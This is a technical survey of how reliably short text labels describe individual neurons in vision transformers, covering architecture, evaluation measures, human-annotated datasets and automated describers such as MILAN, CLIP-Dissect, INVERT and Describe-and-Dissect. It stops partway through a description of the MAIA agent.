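# Reliability of natural-language descriptions of neurons in vision transformers

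## Neurons in a vision transformer and what a description of one claims

A neuron description is a short text, such as "dog fur", that states which inputs make a single neuron of a neural network respond. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, write these descriptions by hand or generate them with other models. They hope to learn what a network has learned from its training data and to find faults before anyone relies on it. For every image x, the network computes a number f(x) at the neuron, called the neuron's activation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a good description as a human-readable approximation of the function f.

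Many descriptions of neurons in vision transformers fail when tested on more images, and researchers have not agreed on why. Part of the trouble is that researchers use the word "neuron" for two different quantities in these networks, and they read the same short description as either a modest claim or a very demanding one.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. A language transformer works on a sequence of word pieces, or tokens. The vision transformer creates a sequence by cutting the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network flattens each patch's pixel values into a list and multiplies the list by a learned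 matrix to produce a vector called the patch token. It then adds a learned position embedding to retain information about the patch's place in the image. In the "Base" size of the model, each token is a vector of 768 numbers. Work on neuron descriptions often uses ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches.

The model also adds a vector called the class token to the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image and takes in information from the patches as it passes through the network. Its final state represents the whole image and is the only input to the classifier at the end.

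The 197 tokens then pass through twelve layers, each with two blocks. In the self-attention block, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. With z for a token's vector and LN for layer normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and offset, one layer computes

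z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

where the attention term also depends on the other tokens. Inside the MLP block there are two matrix multiplications with a non-linear function, GELU, between them:

h = GELU(W₁x + b₁), output = W₂h + b₂

In ViT-Base the first matrix expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and the second brings them back to 768.

The plus signs in the layer equations mean that each block adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, which greatly affects what "neuron" means. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The paper studies language transformers, but vision transformers have the same additive structure.

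### Two quantities with one name

A neuron can be either one of the 3,072 hidden units of an MLP block (an entry of h after the GELU function) or one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector. Either kind has a separate value at each of the 197 tokens, so a researcher who wants one activation per image has to average over the patches, take the maximum, or use the class token's value.

Published studies differ in which values they treat as neurons. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used hidden MLP units in layer 11 of ViT-B/16, the last layer counting from zero, for its crowdsourced comparison of automated describers. It used only the class token's activations, because the other tokens no longer affect the prediction at that point. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also used ViT-B/16 but labelled coordinates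 of the encoder's output. "Neuron 500" is therefore a different quantity in each study, and scores from one do not carry over to the other. Both studies tested CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-text model to match activations to words. Its descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.18 with the hidden units and stayed below 0.1 with the output coordinates. The studies also computed the correlation differently, so the choice of neuron may not explain the whole gap.

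The two kinds of neuron differ in what a low value means. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define the function as

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below x. For a large positive x this probability is close to 1 and the input passes through almost unchanged. For a large negative x it is close to 0, and so is the output. In between the curve dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.17 at x ≈ −0.75, as *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) derives. A hidden unit thus has a floor and something close to an "off" state. There is one oddity at the bottom of the range: an input of −0.75 gives −0.17 while an input of −3 gives about −0.004, so the order of the lowest activations does not follow the order of the inputs behind them. This makes no difference to anyone who looks only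 at a neuron's highest activations.

An output coordinate is a sum of many contributions and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A value of zero does not mean that something is absent. For example, the final layer normalisation, just before the classifier, adds a learned offset to each coordinate, and a matching change in the classifier's bias would exactly cancel any shift in that offset. The sign is also arbitrary, because flipping both a coordinate's sign and the sign of the classifier's weights on it leaves the predictions unchanged. A concept may therefore appear in a coordinate's most negative values, where scores that count only high values as a response can miss it.

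Convolutional networks, the older family of image models, pose neither problem. Their standard non-linearity is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which turns every negative input into zero. A channel in such a network applies one learned filter at every position of the image and yields a two-dimensional map of non-negative numbers, in which zero means the filter did not respond. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau et al., 2020) compared such maps with outlines of objects in the images. One unit in a scene classifier, for example, was active in regions that overlapped with airplanes, although the network's training included no airplane labels. Even the running sum in a ResNet, a convolutional network that adds each block's output to its input, passes through non-linear functions, whereas the transformer's residual stream does not.

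Many labelling methods were developed for this setting and take a map as input. To run them on ViT-B/16, Oikarinen and colleagues had to fill a map with copies of the single class-token value. They warn that this departs from the intended use and may partly explain why some methods did worse on the transformer.

A more basic objection to treating an output coordinate as a neuron comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes spaces with a privileged basis from those without one. In the MLP's hidden layer, the GELU acts on each entry separately, which sets the entries apart from other directions and makes the network somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with them. The residual stream has no such function. Rotating it and undoing the rotation in every matrix that takes input from it would produce a network with the same behaviour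 but different coordinates. The paper therefore usually reserves the word "neuron" for a privileged basis, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the word meaningless elsewhere.

In practice the coordinates are not quite so arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter language model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. If properties lay along random directions, the values should have roughly followed a bell curve, as they did after the researchers applied a random rotation. The effect remained when they replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. They provisionally attribute it to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Training can therefore single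 out some coordinates, but this does not show that those coordinates stand for anything a person could name, and the experiment did not involve images.

### Three readings of a description

When a describer labels a neuron "dog fur", the label can be read weakly, to mean only that the images with the highest activations show dog fur. The traditional check tests this reading by showing people those images and asking whether the label fits. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes an early version for convolutional networks, in which Bolei Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and scored the unit on those images alone. If raters saw a lamp in 50 of the 60, the unit scored 0.83, and any unit scoring above 0.75 counted as an object detector.

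On a strong reading, the neuron is active on all images with dog fur and on no others. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) defined this condition for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL as an activation above zero if and only if the input belongs to the set that the description picks out. A threshold of zero would be arbitrary for an output coordinate of a vision transformer. The researcher therefore has to choose another, such as the top one per cent of the neuron's activations on the probe set (the images on which the researcher records them), and the strong reading is then partly a claim about that threshold.

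On the causal reading, a description claims that later parts of the network use the neuron's value to represent the concept. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving a model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replacing one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checking whether the answer changed accordingly. They audited descriptions that GPT-4 had written and scored highly, and found no evidence that the neurons played this causal role.

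A description can be right on one of these readings and wrong on another. A neuron might track dog fur perfectly while later layers give it almost no weight, and a neuron with a large effect on the prediction might match its description only at the very top of its activation range. In the convolutional scene classifier, though, Bau and colleagues found that a few units mattered a great deal for classification, and that units important to more scene classes tended to match a concept more closely. Most published descriptions cover only what in the image activates a neuron, and the network may still rely on a neuron whose description gets this wrong.

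### Recall and precision

Two quantities distinguish the weak reading of a description from the strong one. Both are calculated by treating the description as a prediction that the neuron will be active wherever the concept is present.

Recall = active images that show the concept ÷ all active images

Precision = active images that show the concept ÷ all images that show the concept

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate them with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active only on the first three.

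| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Its precision is imperfect because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't activate the neuron. "Dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron, but its recall is imperfect because the cat does too. Only "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall.

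Checking a description against a neuron's top-activating images measures only recall, and only for the highest activations, so it cannot catch a description that is too broad. For example, the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, and more than a hundred of those classes are dog breeds. If a neuron is active on 500 of these images, all of terriers, a describer shown the top twenty could reasonably write "dog", and every rater would agree. But the set has more than 5,000 images of dogs, so the precision of "dog" would be below 0.1.

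Older papers may use these terms differently. The work on convolutional networks called the lamp score of 0.83 "precision", but it is a recall under the definitions above. Huang and colleagues use the terms as Oikarinen and colleagues do. They audited a sample of 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier automated test, and found an average precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

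### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

No single concept fully describes a polysemantic neuron, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as one that fires in response to many unrelated features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. These directions overlap, so the features interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together and the network can filter out much of the interference. When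 a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a layer could have exactly as many features as dimensions and still show polysemantic neurons if the features lay along rotated directions. We should expect this where there is no privileged basis, which is directly relevant to the output coordinates of a transformer. If a neuron responds to both dogs and clocks, the description "dog" can have perfect precision and still miss every clock.

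A description can fail for any of three reasons. The neuron may encode no concept that a short text can name. The describer may have missed a concept that the neuron does encode, because it used too few images, relied only on the highest activations, or chose from a vocabulary without the right word. Or the test may wrongly reject a correct description.

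## Labels that rest on human judgement

Before researchers automated the task, neuron descriptions depended on people in one of two ways. In the first, people outlined objects, textures and colours in a collection of images, and a program then looked for neurons that were active in the same places. The best-known example is Network Dissection, from 2017. In the second, people looked at the images that activated a neuron most and wrote down what they had in common. The largest dataset made this way is MILANNOTATIONS, from 2022. Newer methods have replaced both for labelling networks, but researchers still use the images and annotations from the older ones.

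### Matching neurons to annotated images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel of a convolutional network as if its task were to outline one concept, and measured how well it did so. This required images with the concepts already outlined, so they combined five existing collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, a mask marks every pixel where the concept appears, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They merged synonyms and dropped any label with fewer than ten images.

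The matching works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. Each channel has its own T.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, placing each value at the centre of the region that the channel takes its input from at that position (its receptive field). Keep the pixels at or above T and call this set M.
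4. Compare M with the mask L of every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| ÷ Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, the channel is labelled with the highest-scoring one.

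A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low, and the researchers acknowledge that a different value would change the number of detectors, although the ranking of networks stayed the same. Scores are low partly because M covers only about 0.5 per cent of the pixels, whatever the concept is. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9 per cent. A channel active on that colour and nowhere else could reach an IoU of only about 0.005 ÷ 0.09 = 0.055. If a colour covered more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, even a flawless channel would fall below the cut-off. The IoU therefore depends on the concept's size as well as on how well the channel matches it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports an IoU of 0.09 for the airplane unit in the scene classifier, and the best bus and airplane units in deeper networks score above 0.25.

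Bau and colleagues also had people check their program's labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. Raters accepted 37 per cent of the program's labels and 82 per cent of labels written by people for the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They accepted 71 and 91 per cent for the fifth layer. Some disagreements were a matter of taste, as when the program chose "crosswalk" for a unit that people had called "horizontal lines".

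These percentages leave out many units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain that three people first wrote a phrase for each unit. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the three disagreed, and asked other raters whether it was valid. They excluded units whose phrases the raters rejected, which left 882 of 1,376 for the comparison. We therefore know how well the program labelled units that people could already name, but not how well it labelled the other 36 per cent.

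The method's results also depend on the annotated images. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks, even if a person would recognise the concept at once. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) lists units whose labels differed radically between two of the collections that Broden draws on, ADE20k and Pascal. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector on ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.135, and an "airplane" detector on Pascal, with an IoU of 0.079. Each label scored close to zero on the other collection. Perhaps one collection has few airplanes and the other few pool tables, but a researcher who had used only one of them would not have seen the discrepancy.

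*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three convolutional networks. On average, images of buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the three met the older standard that three-quarters of a unit's top 60 images show the object. This doesn't quite refute the labels, because Network Dissection measures how much a unit's activation overlaps with the object within images, while the older standard depends on which whole images activate the unit most. An ImageNet photograph of a street may also contain a bus without having "bus" as its class.

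### Activation maps in a transformer

Network Dissection needs a map in which each position corresponds to a place in the image. A convolutional channel provides one because its value at each position depends only on a fixed window of pixels around the corresponding point. A researcher could arrange a ViT-B/16 neuron's 196 patch values in a 14 by 14 grid and follow the same four steps. But self-attention mixes information between patches, so a high value at one patch may have little to do with what that patch shows. The neuron also lacks the fixed window used in step 3, and the class token does not correspond to any place in the image.

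*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) gives evidence that information about the main object in an image can end up in background patches. The researchers scored the patches of ImageNet photographs in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, where high scores went with features strongly correlated with the class token. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background. When the researchers masked those patches in the input image, accuracy did not fall, even with more than half of the image gone, and in one case it rose by 1.2 per cent. They conclude that the object information had spread into the background during training. The scores apply to whole token vectors, so they do not show how many single neurons carry object information in background patches. If a neuron carried information about a dog but was active on the grass around it, Network Dissection would label the neuron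 "grass".

Masks cannot reveal what some transformer neurons do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces tokens with unusually large values, which appear in uninformative parts of the image, to a small set of "register neurons". Their role does not depend on the content of the image, and the paper notes that correlating their activations with image features cannot uncover it.

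*CoSy* (2024), a later method for evaluating descriptions, presents Network Dissection as designed mainly for convolutional networks. Later work still uses Broden, Network Dissection's labelled image dataset, with other methods. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which generates neuron descriptions, combines Broden's images with the ImageNet validation set to make a larger probe set. In *Which Direction to Choose?*, Kaltampanidis (2025) used Broden's labels to study vision transformers trained without labels, using classifiers that take the class token as input for whole images and the patch tokens for regions. Because these classifiers take a whole vector as input, they show what a layer represents but not what any one neuron does.

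### Asking people to name the neuron

People who name a unit directly are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed crowdworkers the 60 images that most activated a unit. The workers named the theme in their own words and marked every image that did not fit. The researchers also added three images that did not activate the unit, and a worker had to mark all three before submitting. In each layer, around 60 per cent of units had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of the images.

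*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) extended this to about 20,000 units in seven networks, mainly to train an automated captioner called MILAN. The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, includes one vision transformer, DINO, which learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. The dataset covers the first 100 MLP units in each of DINO's twelve layers.

Annotators saw the 15 images that most activated each unit, with a mask highlighting the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 1 per cent. They had to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence. Three people described each unit, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. To take part, workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and an approval rate of 95 per cent. They also had to choose the best description for two neurons from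 another network. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned eight cents for it.

The paper reports agreement between annotators for each network but not for each layer. It measures this agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1.

| Network | Trained on | Units | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 |
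| AlexNet | Places365 (scenes) | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN (image generator) | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO (vision transformer) | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 |

Agreement is low for every model, and the transformer falls in the middle of the range, so these results give no sign that people find transformer neurons harder to describe than convolutional ones. A unit can have a theme and still score low. For example, the three descriptions of one ResNet unit were "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals". The first would cover nearly everything in the other two, but the descriptions share almost no words.

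The wording varies with depth in some networks. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives make up 24 per cent of the words describing units in the first layer and 10 per cent in the fifth, since early units respond more to colours and simple patterns. In DINO, the share is 13 per cent in the first layer and then varies between 4 and 9 per cent with no steady trend.

The instructions, as the paper reproduces them, included no answer for images with nothing in common. They told annotators that the regions might show one thing or several different things, so the natural response was a list. One AlexNet unit got "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". This list could mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that it responds to something the annotator did not notice (perhaps a shape or a shade), or that it has no theme at all. Unlike the 2014 workers, these annotators did not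 mark the images that failed to fit, so the dataset has no direct record of how well each theme fit the images.

### What a handful of top images can support

A description written from 15 images can support only the weak reading. For example, *Are there any 'object detectors'* reports an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. Anyone looking at those images would write "monarch butterfly". But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the test images, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was lowered to catch most of the monarchs, over 99 per cent of the active images showed something else.

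People might also see themes that aren't there. The most careful test of this, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), studied a language transformer. Annotators read sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on one coordinate of the final layer's class token, some contained those with the highest values along a random direction, and some contained sentences chosen at random. The annotators did not know which sets had been chosen at random.

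| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinate | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets, so a theme reported by one person is weak evidence. But two annotators rarely both found a pattern in the same random set, so imagination alone cannot explain the 80 per cent for coordinates. A coordinate's top sentences did have something in common, but it changed with the dataset. One coordinate's top examples were questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and sentences about dated events in another, and across four datasets the average coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the extreme end of almost any direction will contain a cluster of related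 ones.

Similar images may cluster in a vision network too. In convolutional networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that the top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. But Network Dissection, which uses the whole dataset, found that the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent after a random rotation of AlexNet's fifth layer. Some of the rotated directions still looked convincing by eye. One combination of units seemed to detect heads consistently, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit.

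It helps to let people decline to label a unit. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), five annotators could leave an image classifier's activations unnamed. Activations that all five named formed the largest group, and those that nobody named formed the second largest, so the annotators largely agreed on which activations had something to describe. In the AlexNet study, viewers judged whether images generated to activate a unit had an object, animal or place in common, and could answer "no". Fewer than 5 per cent of hidden units got a "yes" from at least 80 per cent of viewers. That is far below the 60 per cent of 2014, although the task was also stricter, since a common colour or texture counted as a "no".

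The researchers who built MILANNOTATIONS call descriptions of this kind "partial" and potentially "noisy". Later researchers have nevertheless treated the annotations as correct answers when scoring automated describers. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) found that, under this scoring, labelling every neuron "depictions" beat every describer it tested, including MILAN. The paper attributes this to the annotations, which often disagree with one another and with the images. The method of comparing texts is probably also at fault, since it can score one vague word above more specific descriptions.

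## Labels written by automated describers

An automated describer is a program that takes a neuron and a set of images and returns a short description of the neuron. Researchers built them because networks have too many neurons for people to label. The MLP blocks of ViT-B/16 alone contain 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden units. Six designs published since 2022 represent the main approaches. They differ in what information the program uses, how it chooses a description, and which descriptions it cannot return.

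| Describer | Information used | Text it chooses | Main limit on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 15 top-activating images with the active regions marked | One that people would write for these images but seldom for others | Its training descriptions |
| CLIP-Dissect | Activations on a whole probe set | The word that best fits the strongly activating images | A fixed word list |
| INVERT | Activations on labelled images | The combination of labels that best separates high activations from low ones | The labels in the dataset |
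| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions of top-activating images and crops | The best of five candidates, tested on generated images | What the captions mention |
| MAIA | Images that it looks up, generates or edits | The one it settles on after its own experiments | Its image tools and its judgement |
| LINE | Scores of earlier candidates | The one whose generated images activate the neuron most | What the image generator can draw |

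Every program except MAIA scores each candidate label and returns the one with the highest score. These programs therefore label even a neuron with no nameable concept, unless the researcher sets a minimum score. All six programs look for text that goes with high activations, so they can miss a concept that corresponds to negative values of a transformer's output coordinate unless the researcher runs them again with the sign flipped.

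### MILAN: a captioner trained on human labels

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* starts with a neuron in a convolutional scene classifier that was active on grass near animals but not on grass without them. A fixed list of concepts is unlikely to include this pattern, but MILAN, the paper's automated describer, can write a phrase for it. MILAN works from the same 15 masked images per neuron as the people who wrote MILANNOTATIONS.

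The researchers trained two models on those human descriptions. One is an image captioner, adapted to take a set of masked images instead of a single picture. It estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write the description d for the image set E. The other is a language model that receives no images and estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for a description with high pointwise mutual information, which is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

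pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that people write for all kinds of neurons. Without a weight, it also penalises ordinary words such as "the", and the results read badly. MILAN therefore multiplies the second term by 0.2.

Suppose the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "dog faces" a probability of 0.08, and people write "animals" for 5 per cent of all neurons and "dog faces" for 0.1 per cent. The captioner alone would choose "animals". With the weighted penalty, "animals" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 and "dog faces" scores −2.53 + 1.38 = −1.15, so MILAN chooses "dog faces". In tests on four convolutional networks that the researchers left out of the training data, the penalty raised agreement with human descriptions by 0.01 to 0.08 on BERTScore.

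MILAN can't search all possible sentences. The captioner builds 50 candidates word by word, keeping only the most probable partial sentences at each step, and MILAN then ranks these 50 by the weighted score. If the captioner gives a description a low probability, MILAN never ranks it, however specific it is. According to *CoSy*, MILAN is also limited on tasks unlike those in MILANNOTATIONS because it needs a hand-collected dataset. MILAN's errors on unfamiliar material are consistent with this limitation. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes and described some neurons with phrases like "similar color patterns". For others, it described the surroundings instead of the marked regions. For a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes.

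To see whether MILAN works on transformers, the researchers trained it only on convolutional neurons and tested it on DINO's MLP units. Its descriptions scored 0.34 against the human ones, compared with 0.28 when it was trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-152, and 0.35 when those two networks were swapped. Moving to a transformer therefore didn't visibly lower the score. But this is weak evidence that the labels are right, since the word "depictions" can outscore every describer on this kind of measure. The researchers call the tests a sanity check of the underlying models, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

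### CLIP-Dissect: matching activations to a word list

*CLIP-Dissect* needs no human descriptions of neurons. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns images into vectors and the other does the same for text, and training pushes the vectors of matching images and texts close together. The researcher supplies a probe set, which needs no labels, and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common English words.

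The program has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every probe image and every word with CLIP.
2. Record the neuron's pooled activation on every probe image.
3. Return the word whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's activations.

The result depends heavily on how the third step measures a match. Cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. The researchers got the best results from a measure they call SoftWPMI, a variant of MILAN's weighted score. For a word t it is

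score(t) = Σ log(1 + p(x ∈ B) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

The sum runs over all probe images x. B is the set of images that strongly activate the neuron, p(x ∈ B) is the probability that x belongs to B, and p(t | x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t given the image. An image that certainly belongs to B contributes log p(t | x), which is very negative if the word fits badly, while one that certainly does not belong contributes log 1 = 0. An image with an even chance of belonging lowers the score by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, however badly the word fits.

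Although CLIP-Dissect records activations on the whole probe set, images that barely activate the neuron have almost no influence on the score. If a neuron responds only to terriers, the thousands of other dogs that leave it inactive don't count directly against "dog". Only the last term in the score counters broad words, by penalising those that are likely for images in general. The researchers acknowledge that the program sometimes returns a more general concept than it should.

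CLIP-Dissect can return "dog" or "fur" but not "dog fur" if its list contains only single words. The CLIP-Dissect paper measured how the list affects labels for the output neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, where the correct label is the class name. It used a sentence-similarity model to compare each label with the class name.

| Word list | Average similarity to the class name |
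|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Every row used the same neurons and probe images, and the program nearly always found the right answer when the list contained it. Most of the error with the common words therefore came from the list. For hidden neurons, nobody knows in advance which words the list needs. The probe set also matters. With the 20,000-word list, the similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.37 when the small photographs of CIFAR-100 replaced the ImageNet images.

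### INVERT: logical combinations of labels

CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP to identify what an image shows. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues object in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) that this adds a second network that nobody fully understands. Their program, INVERT, uses existing human labels for whole images, so it doesn't need outlines of objects. It takes one activation per image, so a researcher can apply it directly to a transformer's class token.

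INVERT measures how well a neuron separates images with a concept from images without it. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and a neuron unrelated to the concept would get 0.5.

The program can combine labels into formulas using AND, OR and NOT. It starts with the single labels that have the highest AUC, extends them by one label at a time, and keeps only the best few formulas at each length. For ImageNet, Bykov and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images with their 1,000 class names and added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the word database WordNet.

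Left to itself, INVERT prefers very narrow labels, usually a single class. The researcher can counter this by requiring the label to cover a minimum share of the images. Bykov and colleagues show the effect on one neuron from ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with formulas of three labels:

| Formula | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
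| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three formulas describe the same neuron, and the choice between them depends on a number the researcher picks. Even the first, which covers about 150 images, is far from satisfying the strong reading. An AUC of 0.96 means that, for each of these vehicle images, an average of about 2,000 of the other 49,850 images (4 per cent) activate the neuron more strongly.

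Bykov and colleagues also test each label for statistical significance. For neuron 592, a class-token neuron in ViT-B/16, a deliberately poor label failed the test with p = 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels had p below 0.005. That comparison is biased in INVERT's favor, because the program had searched more than a thousand labels before the test. If a neuron's activations were random, the AUC of a class with 50 images would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the highest AUC among 1,000 such classes would typically reach 0.63. Almost every random neuron would then have at least one label with p below 0.005. The p-values are valid only if the researcher corrects for the number of labels searched.

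INVERT can only describe neurons using the dataset's labels. With ImageNet's classes and the WordNet categories above them, it can name kinds of things, but a neuron that responds to stripes or to the colour green will get the name of some striped or green object. The NOT operator doesn't solve the problem of negative activations either, because by default a formula may cover at most half of the images, which excludes "NOT dog" on its own.

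### Describe-and-Dissect: captions, a summary and generated images

MILAN writes free text but needs training data, and CLIP-Dissect needs no training but is tied to a list. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* presents Describe-and-Dissect, which combines existing models to avoid both restrictions. It works as follows:

1. Find the probe images that activate the neuron most, cut out the regions with high activation, and add these crops to the probe set. The crops help when the neuron responds to a small detail.
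2. Take the images and crops with the highest activations, and have BLIP, an image captioning model, write a caption for each.
3. Give the captions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, and ask for five short descriptions of what most of them have in common.
4. Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw ten images for each of the five candidates.
5. Run the 50 new images through the network and choose a candidate according to how strongly its images activate the neuron.

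The generated images can help separate features that appear together in the top-activating photographs. If a neuron's top photographs all show sharks in blue water, it is unclear from them whether the neuron responds to the sharks or to the water. The generator can draw blue water without a shark to test whether the water alone activates the neuron.

To select a label in the last step, the program ranks all 50 images by activation and orders the candidates by the ranks of their five best images, giving the best candidate 4 points and the worst 0. It then multiplies the points by the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's images and the neuron's original top images. This discourages labels whose images differ too much from the originals. It also partly undoes the check, because a picture of water with a shark in it resembles the originals more than a picture of water alone.

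GPT-3.5 never receives an image or an activation value. If the neuron responds to a curved edge or a particular shade but BLIP writes "a shark swimming in the ocean" for every photograph, the second step loses that information. The last step only compares the five candidates with one another, so if all five are wrong, it returns the least bad one. The cropping depends on activation maps, which are harder to interpret in a transformer. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found a bug in the program's cropping code for vision transformers.

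### MAIA: an agent that runs its own experiments

Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates only once, whereas a human researcher would use the result to form a new guess and test again. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which automates this process. MAIA is built around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images. GPT-4V receives a task in words, writes a short Python program that runs an experiment on the neuron, gets the results back, and writes the next program. It continues until it is ready to give a description and one or more short labels.

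MAIA's programs can call on these tools:

- a function that returns the neuron's activation on any image, with the most active region highlighted
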